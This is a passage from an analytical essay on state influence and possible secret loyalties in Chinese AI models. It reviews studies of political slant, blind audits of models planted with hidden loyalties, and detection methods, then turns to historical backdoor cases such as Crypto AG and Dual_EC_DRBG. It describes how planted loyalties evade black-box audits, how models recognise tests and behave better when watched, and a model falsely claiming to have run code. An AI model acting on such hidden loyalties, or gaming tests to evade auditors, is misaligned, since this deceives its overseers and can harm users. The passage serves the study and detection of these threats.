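| State-shaped training data | Strongest in the state's own language, with some spillover into related ones | Gradual change as the data changes | Appears in foreign models too |
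| Training to meet published rules | Appears in many languages, perhaps most in Chinese | Increases after new rules or enforcement | Common among Chinese developers, rare elsewhere |
| Hidden instruction | Wherever the principal wants it | Can start suddenly with no new rule | Can affect one lab and spare its neighbours |

**Training data.** There is good evidence that Chinese state media affects models that Chinese officials don't regulate. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched a large public collection of Chinese-language training text for passages that matched articles scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64 percent of the collection and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached almost 24 percent among documents that mentioned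 certain political leaders and institutions.

The researchers then tested whether such text changes a model's answers. They further trained Llama 2, a Meta model with little Chinese in its training data, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on only 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original did almost 80 percent of the time when prompted in Chinese. Ordinary Chinese web text had a weaker effect. The slant also spread to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

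American commercial models showed the predicted pattern. Human judges compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions about China, and rated the Chinese answer more favourable to Beijing 75 percent of the time. Across 37 other countries, models' answers about a government tended to be more favourable in the country's own language if that government controlled the press tightly. The researchers ran most of these tests on older models. Messing, one of the study's authors, has since found that newer models complete memorised state-media phrases at higher rates, though perhaps because they memorise more text in general.

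So a gap between a model's Chinese and English answers, like Kimi K2 Thinking's 26 and 7 percent, is weak evidence that officials gave its developer any instructions. Policy Genome found that DeepSeek's answers about Ukraine were mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian, but several in Russian endorsed Kremlin talking points, according to CEPA. Training data also best explains this result, because Chinese content rules give DeepSeek no obvious reason to favour Moscow only in Russian, while Russian-language training text would have that effect.

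Training data can't easily explain the refusals. Pan and Xu found that the gap between Chinese and foreign models was much larger than the gap between languages within one model. The gap between Chinese and foreign models also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions about Chinese politics. If Chinese models were just weaker, or had been trained on different text, they should have done badly on those questions too.

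The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less often than the other Chinese models. This also suggests that the rules may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM's university background might also explain the difference, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved that the rules caused the refusals.

In its report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, which Pan and Xu quote, China's internet regulator said that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that other companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. This is much more direct evidence of state influence than any test score. It also shows that the first two causes overlap, since a rule can change what a company puts in its training data.

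CEIAS's results are consistent with companies being overcautious about the rules. Under a Chinese technical standard, a model must respond acceptably to at least 90 percent of a 2,000-question test set, and a refusal can count as acceptable. A company worried about failing might train its model to use official phrases in response to any question about a topic like human rights, even a question about Estonia. The large gap between Kimi and Qwen suggests that companies have considerable freedom in how they comply.

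All of these results can be explained without a secret state order. Such an order would be easiest to recognise if one lab's model suddenly changed its answers on a subject that the published rules didn't cover. This pattern appeared without state involvement at the American company xAI, which acknowledged that a change to the software behind its Grok chatbot had steered the bot towards a particular political topic. Uren (2025) compares this case with CrowdStrike's finding in the title *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*.

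The China Media Project found what looks like an instruction in Alibaba's Qwen3 to describe China favorably. When a researcher asked about China's international reputation and got the model to reveal its reasoning, the output included principles such as keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism. For the United States, the stated aim was to be neutral and objective. This is good evidence that Qwen3 treats China differently, but the principles could have come from training to satisfy the regulator, and a model's account of its own instructions isn't always accurate.

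These tests are bad at detecting an order that agrees with the published rules. If an official phoned a lab and asked for firmer answers on Taiwan, the new model would look like one from a lab that was following those rules more carefully.

### Whether the slant passes to new models

Political slant might also pass to other models through distillation. In July 2026 Semafor reported that CTGT, a San Francisco AI company, had trained a model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash, then compared the two on 152 pairs of prompts, each a question about China and a similar one that didn't mention it. AI models from four American labs judged the answers.

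The censorship did not carry over to the new model. DeepSeek's model claimed there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps, while the new one said that evidence showed the state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities".

CrowdStrike found that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers had the same coding bias as R1, often in a stronger form. *R1dacted* (2025) studied the censorship in locally run copies of R1. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to models trained on its answers.

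Both findings could be right if the transfer of censorship depends on which answers the new model learns from. CTGT built its model for financial work. If few of the training examples touched on politics, the model would have had little chance to learn DeepSeek's refusals. A model trained on a broader sample might copy them. CTGT tested only one pair of models and didn't establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

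The result is reassuring for a bank that wants a cheap model for pricing options. It does little to distinguish between the three causes, because a slant from any of them might not carry over if the training examples avoided the subject. The test also did not cover backdoors.

### The testers' own interests

Many of the testers had a reason to want a particular result. President Trump's AI plan directs CAISI to look for "malign foreign influence" in rivals' systems. When CAISI published its DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to announce that "American AI dominates". An Estonian intelligence service and a Swedish defence agency have similar reasons to look for Chinese propaganda. The European Union funded the Policy Genome test.

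Private testers have interests too. CrowdStrike sells protection against security flaws, and CTGT sells distilled models, although it says the ones it ships don't use Chinese models. Pan and Xu disclosed that they own shares in American technology companies. Waight and colleagues declared ties to the industry, including one author's new job at Google DeepMind.

The choice of questions is probably a bigger problem than outright dishonesty. CAISI's score measures only agreement with Beijing's talking points, so an American model that repeated every White House talking point could still score zero. A fairer test would also measure each model's agreement with the government of its developer's country.

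In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) used the six official languages of the United Nations to ask 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures. They found refusals or omissions in all three groups, mostly tailored to the audience in the developer's home country. Censorship alone is therefore poor evidence of control by a security service, though this finding doesn't show that the three groups are equally censored.

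Tests that use open weights and published questions depend least on trust in the tester. A sceptic in Beijing could download R1 and ask it Pan and Xu's 145 questions. The Estonian examples can't be checked this way. The basic finding is also more credible because testers with different interests agree on it. CTGT's result made Chinese models look safer to build on, yet CTGT too reported that DeepSeek's own model refused or whitewashed sensitive questions.

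### Evidence of deliberate backdoors

There is no solid public evidence that anyone in the Chinese state or a Chinese lab has planted a backdoor in a released model. Semafor reached the same conclusion in its report on CTGT's test. CAISI reported weak safeguards and, in some cases, political slant in DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM, but no planted trigger. The US order banning DeepSeek from civilian agencies claimed only that its models "may" contain malware or other vulnerabilities.

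CrowdStrike's result comes closest to evidence of a planted trigger, because particular words made the code R1 wrote worse. But the words only made serious flaws more likely, most of the code still had none, and CrowdStrike itself favored an innocent explanation. The best-documented planted trigger in a DeepSeek model is the jailbreak text that Pliny the Liberator, an outsider with no known link to any state, hid in public code.

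The lack of evidence should lower suspicion only slightly, because few of these tests could have found a well-made backdoor. Most used political questions or known attacks. CrowdStrike's test, the broadest search for triggers, covered 121 descriptions of a customer. A backdoor triggered only by the name of one electricity company would almost certainly have gone unnoticed.

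## Experiments on whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty

When testers find no backdoor in a released model, they can't tell whether the model is clean or they missed something, because nobody outside the lab knows the right answer. In a blind audit, one team trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another team looks for it without knowing what it is. Because the first team knows the answer, it can count how often the auditors were right, which gives a detection rate. If some of the models are clean, it can also count false accusations.

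Marks and colleagues ran the best-known early audit of this kind in 2025. They trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward signal (the scores that guide training) and to conceal this. The hidden objective wasn't a loyalty to anyone. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Such exercises are hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't audit the same model again.

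### Lamerton and Roger's audits of three loyal models

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes the experiment closest to the problem of state-linked labs. Lamerton and Roger trained three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-2.5 model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician, whose name they withheld. The models behaved like ordinary assistants until a user expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help the politician. Then the models encouraged harmful acts, including political violence.

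Lamerton and Roger first checked that the planting had worked. In new conversations that met the condition, all three models showed the loyalty about 70 percent of the time. In similar conversations that didn't meet it, they did so at most 2.5 percent of the time. When a different politician stood to benefit, the figure was at most 1 percent.

They then ran black-box audits at five levels of knowledge, from an auditor who knew only that models can have hidden objectives to one who knew both the principal and the condition. Five of the methods were static, meaning that the auditor worked from a prepared list of prompts:

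- asking the model directly whom it serves;
- writing the first words of the model's answer, so that it has to continue a confession;
- doing the same in a pretend private notepad;
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continues a piece of text;
- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own.

Each method ran ten prompts three times each, which gave 30 answers per model at each level. An AI judge flagged suspicious answers, and the researchers checked every flag by hand and found that about a third were wrong.

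They also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations and adapts as it goes. It ran 20 audits per model at each level.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Best result for any static method | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | No clear difference from untrained models |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | No clear difference |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the condition | 0% | No clear difference |
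| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 17% | No clear difference |
| 5 | The principal and the condition | 33% | Loyal behaviour in 40–50% of audits of the trained models, but in 70% for one untrained model |

The zeros come from small samples. The five methods together gave 150 answers per model at each level, and a true rate of up to about 2 percent could still produce zero in 150 answers.

The level 3 result is perhaps the most discouraging, because those auditors knew what kind of user would trigger the loyalty and still found nothing. Without the politician's name, they probably had no good way to construct a conversation in which that politician would benefit.

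The 17 percent at level 4 means that the 7-billion-parameter model gave revealing answers to 5 of 30 direct questions. An auditor needs only one true admission, and at that rate 30 questions would almost certainly produce it. But it would be hard to recognise, because models under this kind of pressure often invent hidden loyalties they don't have. Lamerton and Roger could pick out the true admissions because they already knew what the loyalty was.

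Auditors of a state-linked lab would usually start near level 4, since they would have a good idea of the principal. If they were worried about China's Ministry of State Security, for example, they wouldn't need to check for loyalty to every politician in the world. Even at that level, Petri couldn't reliably tell loyal models from untrained ones.

### False accusations at full knowledge

At level 5 the auditors could act out the exact situation that triggers the loyalty, so the behaviour finally appeared, in 8 of 20 Petri audits of the smallest trained model. But the untrained version of the same model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20, so an auditor with only the transcripts could easily have accused the wrong model. A small model with weak safeguards may go along with an angry user, whichever politician the user supports.

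As a remedy, Lamerton and Roger repeated the audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other politicians in place of the principal. The true principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. With the static methods, 18 percent of the answers about the true principal revealed the loyalty, compared with 4 to 8 percent for the others.

The same control would make sense for a real model. If testers found that a DeepSeek model helped with a request that favoured a Chinese agency, they would need to try the same request on behalf of, say, an Indian agency and a British one. *A framework for detecting secret loyalties in AI*, a participant's project from a July 2026 hackathon, used this approach on a 7-billion-parameter model with a planted loyalty. The model denied any loyalty when asked directly. In paired business scenarios that differed only in the company's name, it recommended strict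 scrutiny for one company and made excuses for the other. This was a weekend's work on one small model, so it is only a hint that paired tests might detect loyalties that direct questioning misses.

### Two calculations about the size of the search

Auditors who don't know the condition have to hope that they meet it by chance. Suppose that a loyalty shows in 70 percent of the conversations that meet its condition, as in Lamerton and Roger's models, and that 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations meets it. (The second number is invented.) The chance of seeing the behaviour in one random test is then 0.7 × 1/10,000, or 0.00007. The chance of seeing it at least once in 1,000 tests is:

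1 − (1 − 0.00007)^1,000 ≈ 0.07

An auditor running 1,000 random tests would have only about a 7 percent chance of finding the hidden loyalty, and would need about 43,000 tests to reach 95 percent. An auditor who knew the condition that triggers the loyalty and the principal it serves could have a 91 percent chance of finding it with two targeted conversations.

This calculation assumes that the auditor would notice the behaviour the first time it appeared. That is reasonable for a model that encourages violence, but much less so for one that slightly underestimates troop numbers in an intelligence report.

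The alternative is to search systematically. Lamerton and Roger suggest listing plausible principals and conditions, then testing every combination against matched controls. With 50 principals, 200 conditions and 20 runs for each combination, this takes 200,000 audits.

They call brute-force search over even a moderately broad list computationally prohibitive. That may be too pessimistic for a government. If each audit cost one dollar (also an invented number), the whole search would cost $200,000. An auditor who suspected a particular state could also shorten the list. Checking five Chinese state bodies with the same 200 conditions would take only 20,000 audits.

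False leads and missing entries seem like bigger problems than cost. If 1 percent of the 10,000 combinations looked loyal by chance, the auditors would have about 100 false leads to investigate alongside the true one. If the real condition isn't among the 200, extra runs won't help.

### Screening the training data

Someone with access to the training data can look for the planted examples directly. Lamerton and Roger mixed their planted examples into ordinary conversations at three levels of dilution and drew 100 random conversations from each mix. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5.

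| Planted share of the data | Planted conversations expected in a sample of 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Of those, actually planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | About 12 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | About 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | About 3 | 3 | 1 |

These counts are so small that, in the most diluted mix, one more or one fewer correct flag would have changed the result from one in three to two in three or none. Still, screening found something at every dilution, while no static audit found anything at the first three levels. The models trained on the diluted data kept their loyalty in 55 to 65 percent of the relevant conversations, but Petri brought it out in only 3 of 300 audits.

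The screen probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of the planted conversations. Missing the rest matters little if the aim is to raise an alarm, because a full data set would contain many more planted conversations. False alarms could be a bigger problem. Two ordinary conversations in each sample got the top rating, and at that rate a million ordinary conversations would produce about 20,000 flags for someone to check.

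The test was also fairly easy for the screen because the planted conversations encouraged political violence. A security service could plant examples that don't look alarming. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites experiments in which a model picked up behaviours from data that seemed innocuous, and warns that an attacker could split the planting between training stages so that neither looks suspicious alone. Screening is therefore a good defence against crude planting, but outsiders can screen the data only if the lab gives it to them.

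### AuditBench and the case for looking inside a model

Lamerton and Roger tested only black-box methods and thought white-box ones might do better. Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two kinds on a much larger scale. They built 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some sounded harmless, like constant flattery. One was a secret loyalty, in which the model subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess.

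The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set-up and then made ten guesses. The researchers counted a success if any of the ten was right.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
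| Chat, plus a white-box tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus answers with the first words already written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus messages the model wrote in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus free continuation of text | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for the agent. The same methods without the helper were no better than plain chat, mainly because the agent used them badly or not at all. In two-thirds of the runs where free continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

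White-box tools raised the auditor's average success from 40 percent with chat alone to 47 percent on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the lighter training against confession. On models with more thorough training against confession, the tools made the auditor slightly worse. In a model that cheated on programming tests, one tool pointed to concepts about the format of such tests, but the auditor didn't use this evidence and kept asking general questions about puzzles. The auditor was Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a stronger one might get much more out of the same tools.

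The hardest models to audit had learned their behaviour from example conversations and had been trained more thoroughly not to confess it. The agent succeeded on them only 22 percent of the time, averaged across tools. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

These rates give a rough idea of how much an unsuccessful search should reassure someone. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, and that the audit never flags a clean model. If the audit would catch a loyalty 22 percent of the time, finding nothing should lower her estimate to about 8 percent. If it would catch one 58 percent of the time, her estimate should fall to about 4.5 percent. Both estimates are probably too low, since a real auditor with ten guesses wouldn't know which one was right.

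### Probes for a planted loyalty

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In 2024, Anthropic researchers used simple probes to detect backdoored models known as sleeper agents. Lamerton and Roger note that it remains unclear whether probes would work on models trained to evade such methods.

White-box methods should plausibly find loyalties more easily than arbitrary backdoors. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, a model loyal to a person or body must represent that principal differently from others and give its interests special status. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, similarly see the specific principal as a starting point for defenders. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* is more cautious, because a model also represents China's president differently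 from other people just by knowing a lot about him, and this may be hard to tell apart from loyalty. A narrow loyalty might also work through simple associations that leave little trace.

2vane's *LoyalLens*, a small software project from 2026, reports a probe that perfectly separated a loyal model from a clean one, even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. But the probe needed a clean model for comparison, trained on the same data apart from about 120 answer tokens, and a lab under suspicion is unlikely to supply one. The probe also worked for only one principal at a time. This is weak evidence from an anonymous developer, though it suggests that the model contains information about the loyalty.

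### Retraining a small part of the model

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, published a different approach in November. A model that already has a behaviour somewhere in its weights should need less training to show it openly. Their method goes roughly like this:

1. Write a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
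2. Train the suspect model on them briefly, letting only a small share of the adjustable parameters change, usually 3 to 25 percent.
3. Do the same with a similar model that probably lacks the behaviour, or train the suspect model on unrelated behaviours.
4. Compare how much was learned in each case.

The method depends on limiting how many parameters can change. If too few can change, no model learns anything, and if all of them can, every model learns the behaviour and the difference between models disappears.

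The researchers first tested partial retraining on five models that misbehaved only when the prompt suggested that nobody would review the answers. Ten ordinary attacks, with 100 answers each, couldn't distinguish these models from clean twins, but partial retraining separated all five pairs. When the researchers had no clean twins and compared behaviours within each model instead, the method identified the right behaviour in four cases out of five. It also separated seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, even though the examples were related to the hidden behaviours but didn't match them exactly.

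The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had deliberately planted. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. With 5 percent of the model's parameters free to change, the method produced this behaviour at 64 percent of the level reached by full retraining. It reached zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which earlier searches had not found in the model.

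This looks like the most useful method tested so far for outsiders with open weights, because they can use it without knowing the trigger, though they must guess the behaviour. Kane and colleagues didn't compare it with other methods in a realistic audit, and the seven AuditBench models did not include the one that favours Russia.

The method would also be hard to apply to DeepSeek, because a model trained on Chinese text and tuned to satisfy Chinese content rules would probably learn to praise Beijing quickly even without a secret loyalty. The result would point to a security service only if the model learned examples favouring that service faster than examples favouring another Chinese state body.

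### Comparing the insides of two models

Auditors can also compare models without deciding in advance which differences to look for. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) built a tool, described in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, that breaks two models' internal activity into features, patterns that often correspond to a single concept. It separates the features the models share from those only one of them has.

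Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and found a feature in Qwen that the researchers labelled "CCP alignment". Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It answered more truthfully when the researchers turned the feature down, and produced propaganda when they turned it up. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. Turning it up changed a balanced answer into an assertion of American superiority, while turning it down had no notable effect.

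The Chinese Communist Party feature appeared in all five runs of the method, and the American feature appeared in four. The researchers also found a party feature in a small DeepSeek model, but this result is not fully independent because DeepSeek had built the model on Qwen3-8B.

This is good evidence that the slant in these models' answers has an identifiable internal cause. But Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features came from. The party feature could have come from training data shaped by the state, training to satisfy published rules, or a secret instruction.

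The method also gives many false positives, and most of the features it assigned to one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Earlier work had led the researchers to expect political features, but they also found an unexpected one that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text in an OpenAI model. That discovery is more encouraging for audits.

A rare loyalty would be harder to find this way than an everyday slant. The tool learned its features from general web text and chats, so it probably has no feature for a condition that never occurred in that material. Anthropic suggests using the method to compare each new version of a model with the last, which would suit a lab suspected of a sudden change. But the researchers report in the paper that the method can work poorly when one model is a retrained version of the other.

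### Models that recognise tests

All of the black-box methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. In June 2026, Neo Research, a safety testing lab in Singapore, reported how often several models recognised a test and changed their answers in fictional scenarios that threatened their goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 did so 60 percent of the time, Zhipu's GLM 5.1 39 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 percent, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest rate, at nearly 80 percent.

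Recognising tests therefore seems to come with greater ability and is not a sign of state control. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning. In its written reasoning, V4 Pro noticed that the scenario was fictional but didn't consistently act on this, so the score could rise as DeepSeek's models improve.

An earlier experiment suggests that recognizing a test changes how a model behaves. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, researchers told Claude to assess whether it was in a test before acting. It misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test and more when it stated that the situation was real. Good behavior in a test is therefore less informative than bad behavior.

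A secret loyalty could be designed to exploit this. Lamerton and Roger told their level 3 auditors that one condition for the loyalty was evidence that the situation was real and not a researcher's probe. It is unclear whether their small models could judge this well, but a more capable model might. In the first calculation above, the 70 percent would then fall towards zero for any conversation that looked like a test, and running more such conversations would achieve little. Open weights help somewhat, since testers can replay real users' conversations without the lab knowing. Partial retraining may also be less vulnerable, because it doesn't depend on reproducing the condition.

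### How a state's effort would differ from these experiments

The models with planted loyalties are small. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has more than 60 times as many parameters as the largest one in Lamerton and Roger's study. But it isn't obvious that size favours the attacker. When auditors had full knowledge and used the static methods, they got revealing answers from the study's largest model 17 percent of the time and from its smallest only 5 percent.

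How researchers plant behaviours probably matters more. They usually add one behaviour to a finished model through brief extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this changes a small and fairly readable part of the model, which may make the model easier to audit than one whose behaviour developed more diffusely. A security service that controlled a lab could shape a model throughout its training. A service without that control might still get some of the same access through covert insiders. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have such insiders in leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated.

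Such a lab could also run the public auditing tools on its own model and keep retraining it until the tools found nothing. AuditBench gives some idea of the effect. Its models were harder to audit when they had been trained more thoroughly not to confess, even though the researchers were not trying to defeat every tool.

Broader loyalties might be even harder to catch. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* treats it as an open question whether current methods can produce a model that judges for itself when and how to help its principal. In a scenario by Banerjee and Aarne, a compromised coding model adds security flaws at a rate within the normal range for AI-written software. No single flaw would look deliberate, so an auditor would have to find a pattern in who was harmed.

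A state security service would have a harder task than Lamerton and Roger because it would want a more dependable loyalty. Their models had to behave as planned only in an experiment, and even there the loyalty failed to appear in 30 percent of the conversations that should have triggered it. A loyalty that appeared often enough to influence many decisions would give auditors more chances to see it, while one that appeared only for a single target would be harder to detect but less useful.

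Publishing the weights would add a lasting risk for the security service. The lab can't recall copies once other people have them, so auditors with better tools could still find a loyalty years later that every audit in 2026 had missed.

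## Past inspections of technology firms suspected of serving a state

No one has publicly caught a security service hiding a loyalty in an AI model, so auditors have no confirmed case to test their methods on, but older technologies provide a few. Researchers and governments have suspected cipher machines, encryption standards, phone networks and antivirus software of secretly serving a state, and sometimes the public later learned whether they were right.

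### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to governments worldwide. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, signed a secret agreement to run it jointly, according to DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020). Many of the machines it exported had encryption weak enough for the two services to break.

At least one engineer, Peter Frutiger, worked this out. He travelled to Damascus several times to deal with complaints about Syria's machines, and fixed their weaknesses without permission. The NSA then complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic messages, and in 1977 the company's chief executive fired him, according to The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6*.

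The same year, Crypto AG's former head of research, possibly Frutiger, told the Swiss federal police that American and German intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into its machines. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, the police then asked the army's signals office for help, but the office didn't get a suitable machine until 1982, from a neighbouring country. In 1983 the office concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. The circuits didn't match the user manual, which could have meant tampering or just an inaccurate manual. The engineers were also checking whether someone had altered the machines, a test that could miss a cipher designed to be weak from the start.

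The police tried again in 1994, after Iran had jailed a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, for nine months and the press had taken up his story. They interviewed Bühler and 20 current and former employees, directors and advisers. Only two could report alleged tampering, and the rest had only heard rumours. The police traced the ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein with some West German capital, and closed the inquiry in 1995 without learning who owned the company.

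Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had learned in autumn 1993 that the CIA and BND owned the company, but it told the police that it had no sign that foreign services were behind it. The service wanted to exploit the company's weak machines itself, and later did so with American consent. The committee found that the service had no authority to put its own intelligence interests ahead of a criminal inquiry.

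In 1997 the police gave Crypto AG, at its request, a letter summarising their inconclusive investigation. A customer who saw the letter could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the police had cleared the company.

A leaked internal CIA history settled the matter. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) and German and Swiss broadcasters reported selected passages from it in February 2020, but by that November they had not published the document itself. *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier, 2020) noted that people had long known about the rigged machines and that the classified detail was new. The Swiss committee got its own copy and had no doubt that it was authentic, despite some errors about Switzerland. It also obtained operational files that had turned up in a former military bunker before its inquiry began, and called their survival a stroke of luck. Swiss intelligence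 had destroyed other records from foreign partner services as late as 2014.

Every check found that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could examine the machines they bought and influence their design. Another Swiss manufacturer did sell the government insecure devices, and officials found and fixed weaknesses in several types of machine.

### Dual_EC_DRBG

Encryption depends on numbers that an attacker can't predict. Dual_EC_DRBG is a method for generating them that the NSA promoted and the US standards agency, NIST, published in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Points on such a curve can be multiplied by whole numbers, but working backwards to find the multiplier is infeasible. The generator holds a secret number, called its state, and each round goes like this:

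1. Multiply P by the state. The horizontal coordinate of the result is a new secret number, r.
2. Multiply Q by r. Output the horizontal coordinate of the result, without its first 16 bits.
3. Multiply P by r. The horizontal coordinate of the result becomes the next state.

The standard did not explain where Q came from. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Shumow and Ferguson, in *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, pointed out that some number e must exist for which eQ = P. Someone who knew e could take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and so find the point rQ. Multiplying that point by e gives:

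e × rQ = r × eQ = rP

The x-coordinate of rP is the generator's next state, so the attacker can predict all of its later output. The attack needs just 32 bytes of output, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a website by researchers who studied the generator.

Shumow and Ferguson had proved that a backdoor was possible, but not that anyone held the key. The key is a number, e, which exists however Q was chosen, but only someone who had picked e first, or had otherwise arranged to know it, could use it. Among the readers who responded to the blog post *Is there a backdoor in NIST’s SP800-90 Dual Ec pseudorandom number generator?* (2007), one was appalled at the NSA and another thought a real backdoor unlikely. *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG* (Schneier, 2007) advised people not to use the generator under any circumstances, partly because it made little engineering sense. It was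 about a thousand times slower than the alternatives in the same standard.

According to Project Bullrun, patent filings show that the Canadian company Certicom already knew about the possible backdoor by 2005 and that the NSA had been told by then. Niederhagen recounts in *Dual EC* that other researchers reported separate weaknesses in early 2006 and that NIST published the standard anyway. The security company RSA had made the generator the default in one of its products in 2004.

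The suspicion became widely accepted only in September 2013, when newspapers reported on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden that described an effort to weaken encryption standards. NIST then recommended against using the generator, according to Route Fifty's *Suspect NIST crypto standard long thought to have a back door* (2013). Reuters later reported that RSA had received $10 million in a deal that made the generator its default. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Nobody has published e, so the evidence for a back door is still limited to the leaked documents, the generator's odd design and the reported payment to RSA.

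A backdoor can also help someone other than its maker. In 2015 the network company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers worked out that an intruder had replaced the value of Q, a constant in the firewalls' random number generator, apparently to read the traffic.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

The NSA also supplied the starting numbers, or seeds, for a set of elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000 and that now protect much of the internet. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, stressed that these seeds are separate from the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG. But they drew suspicion for a similar reason, as the NSA had never explained them.

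A public function scrambles each seed to produce a curve, so the NSA could not choose a weak curve directly. But it could have tried a huge number of seeds until one produced a curve with a flaw that only it knew about. In 2017 the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described how someone with 2^70 possible seeds might do this if enough weak curves existed.

According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the best available explanation of the curve seeds came from Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee who recalled making them from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". He couldn't remember the exact words, and he died in 2023. Volunteers spent years trying to guess the sentence.

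In October 2026 an unreleased Claude model solved the problem in under half an hour, without that story as a clue. It guessed that a programmer in the 1990s would have used a common random number generator, and compared 34 variants with the published seeds. In several seeds, certain bits were always zero, which is typical of one generator that comes with the C programming language. Claude then reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to its starting point. The ten starting values it recovered were all clock times between May 1997 and April 1998, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026).

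In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes writing his own program and getting the same seeds. He also estimated how many seeds the NSA could have chosen from. If it could have started the generator at any of the roughly 63 million seconds in two years and taken any of the first 16 suitable seeds, it had about a billion options, or roughly 30 bits. That rules out Bernstein and Lange's method. If finding a weak curve took about 2^70 tries, a billion tries would have roughly a one in a trillion chance of success.

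The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published. Valsorda found no good reason why the agency skipped the others, though his estimate allows generously for this. The origin of one less important seed is also still unknown.

The NSA seems to have done nothing sinister with the seeds, yet Solinas's story was wrong, so an honest witness can mislead an investigation. The NSA was also lucky that its programmer used such a crude generator. Seeds from a good source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, would have contained no pattern to find, and nobody could have cleared the agency this way. AI models may settle more old suspicions like this one if labs continue their cryptography research despite the NSA's reported request to pause it.

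### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

British officials worried that China could use Huawei's equipment to spy on phone networks or shut them down. In 2010 Huawei opened an evaluation centre in Banbury, near Oxford, where a few dozen staff with high-level British security clearances could examine the company's equipment and source code. This was one of the most thorough inspections of a foreign technology company that any government has arranged.

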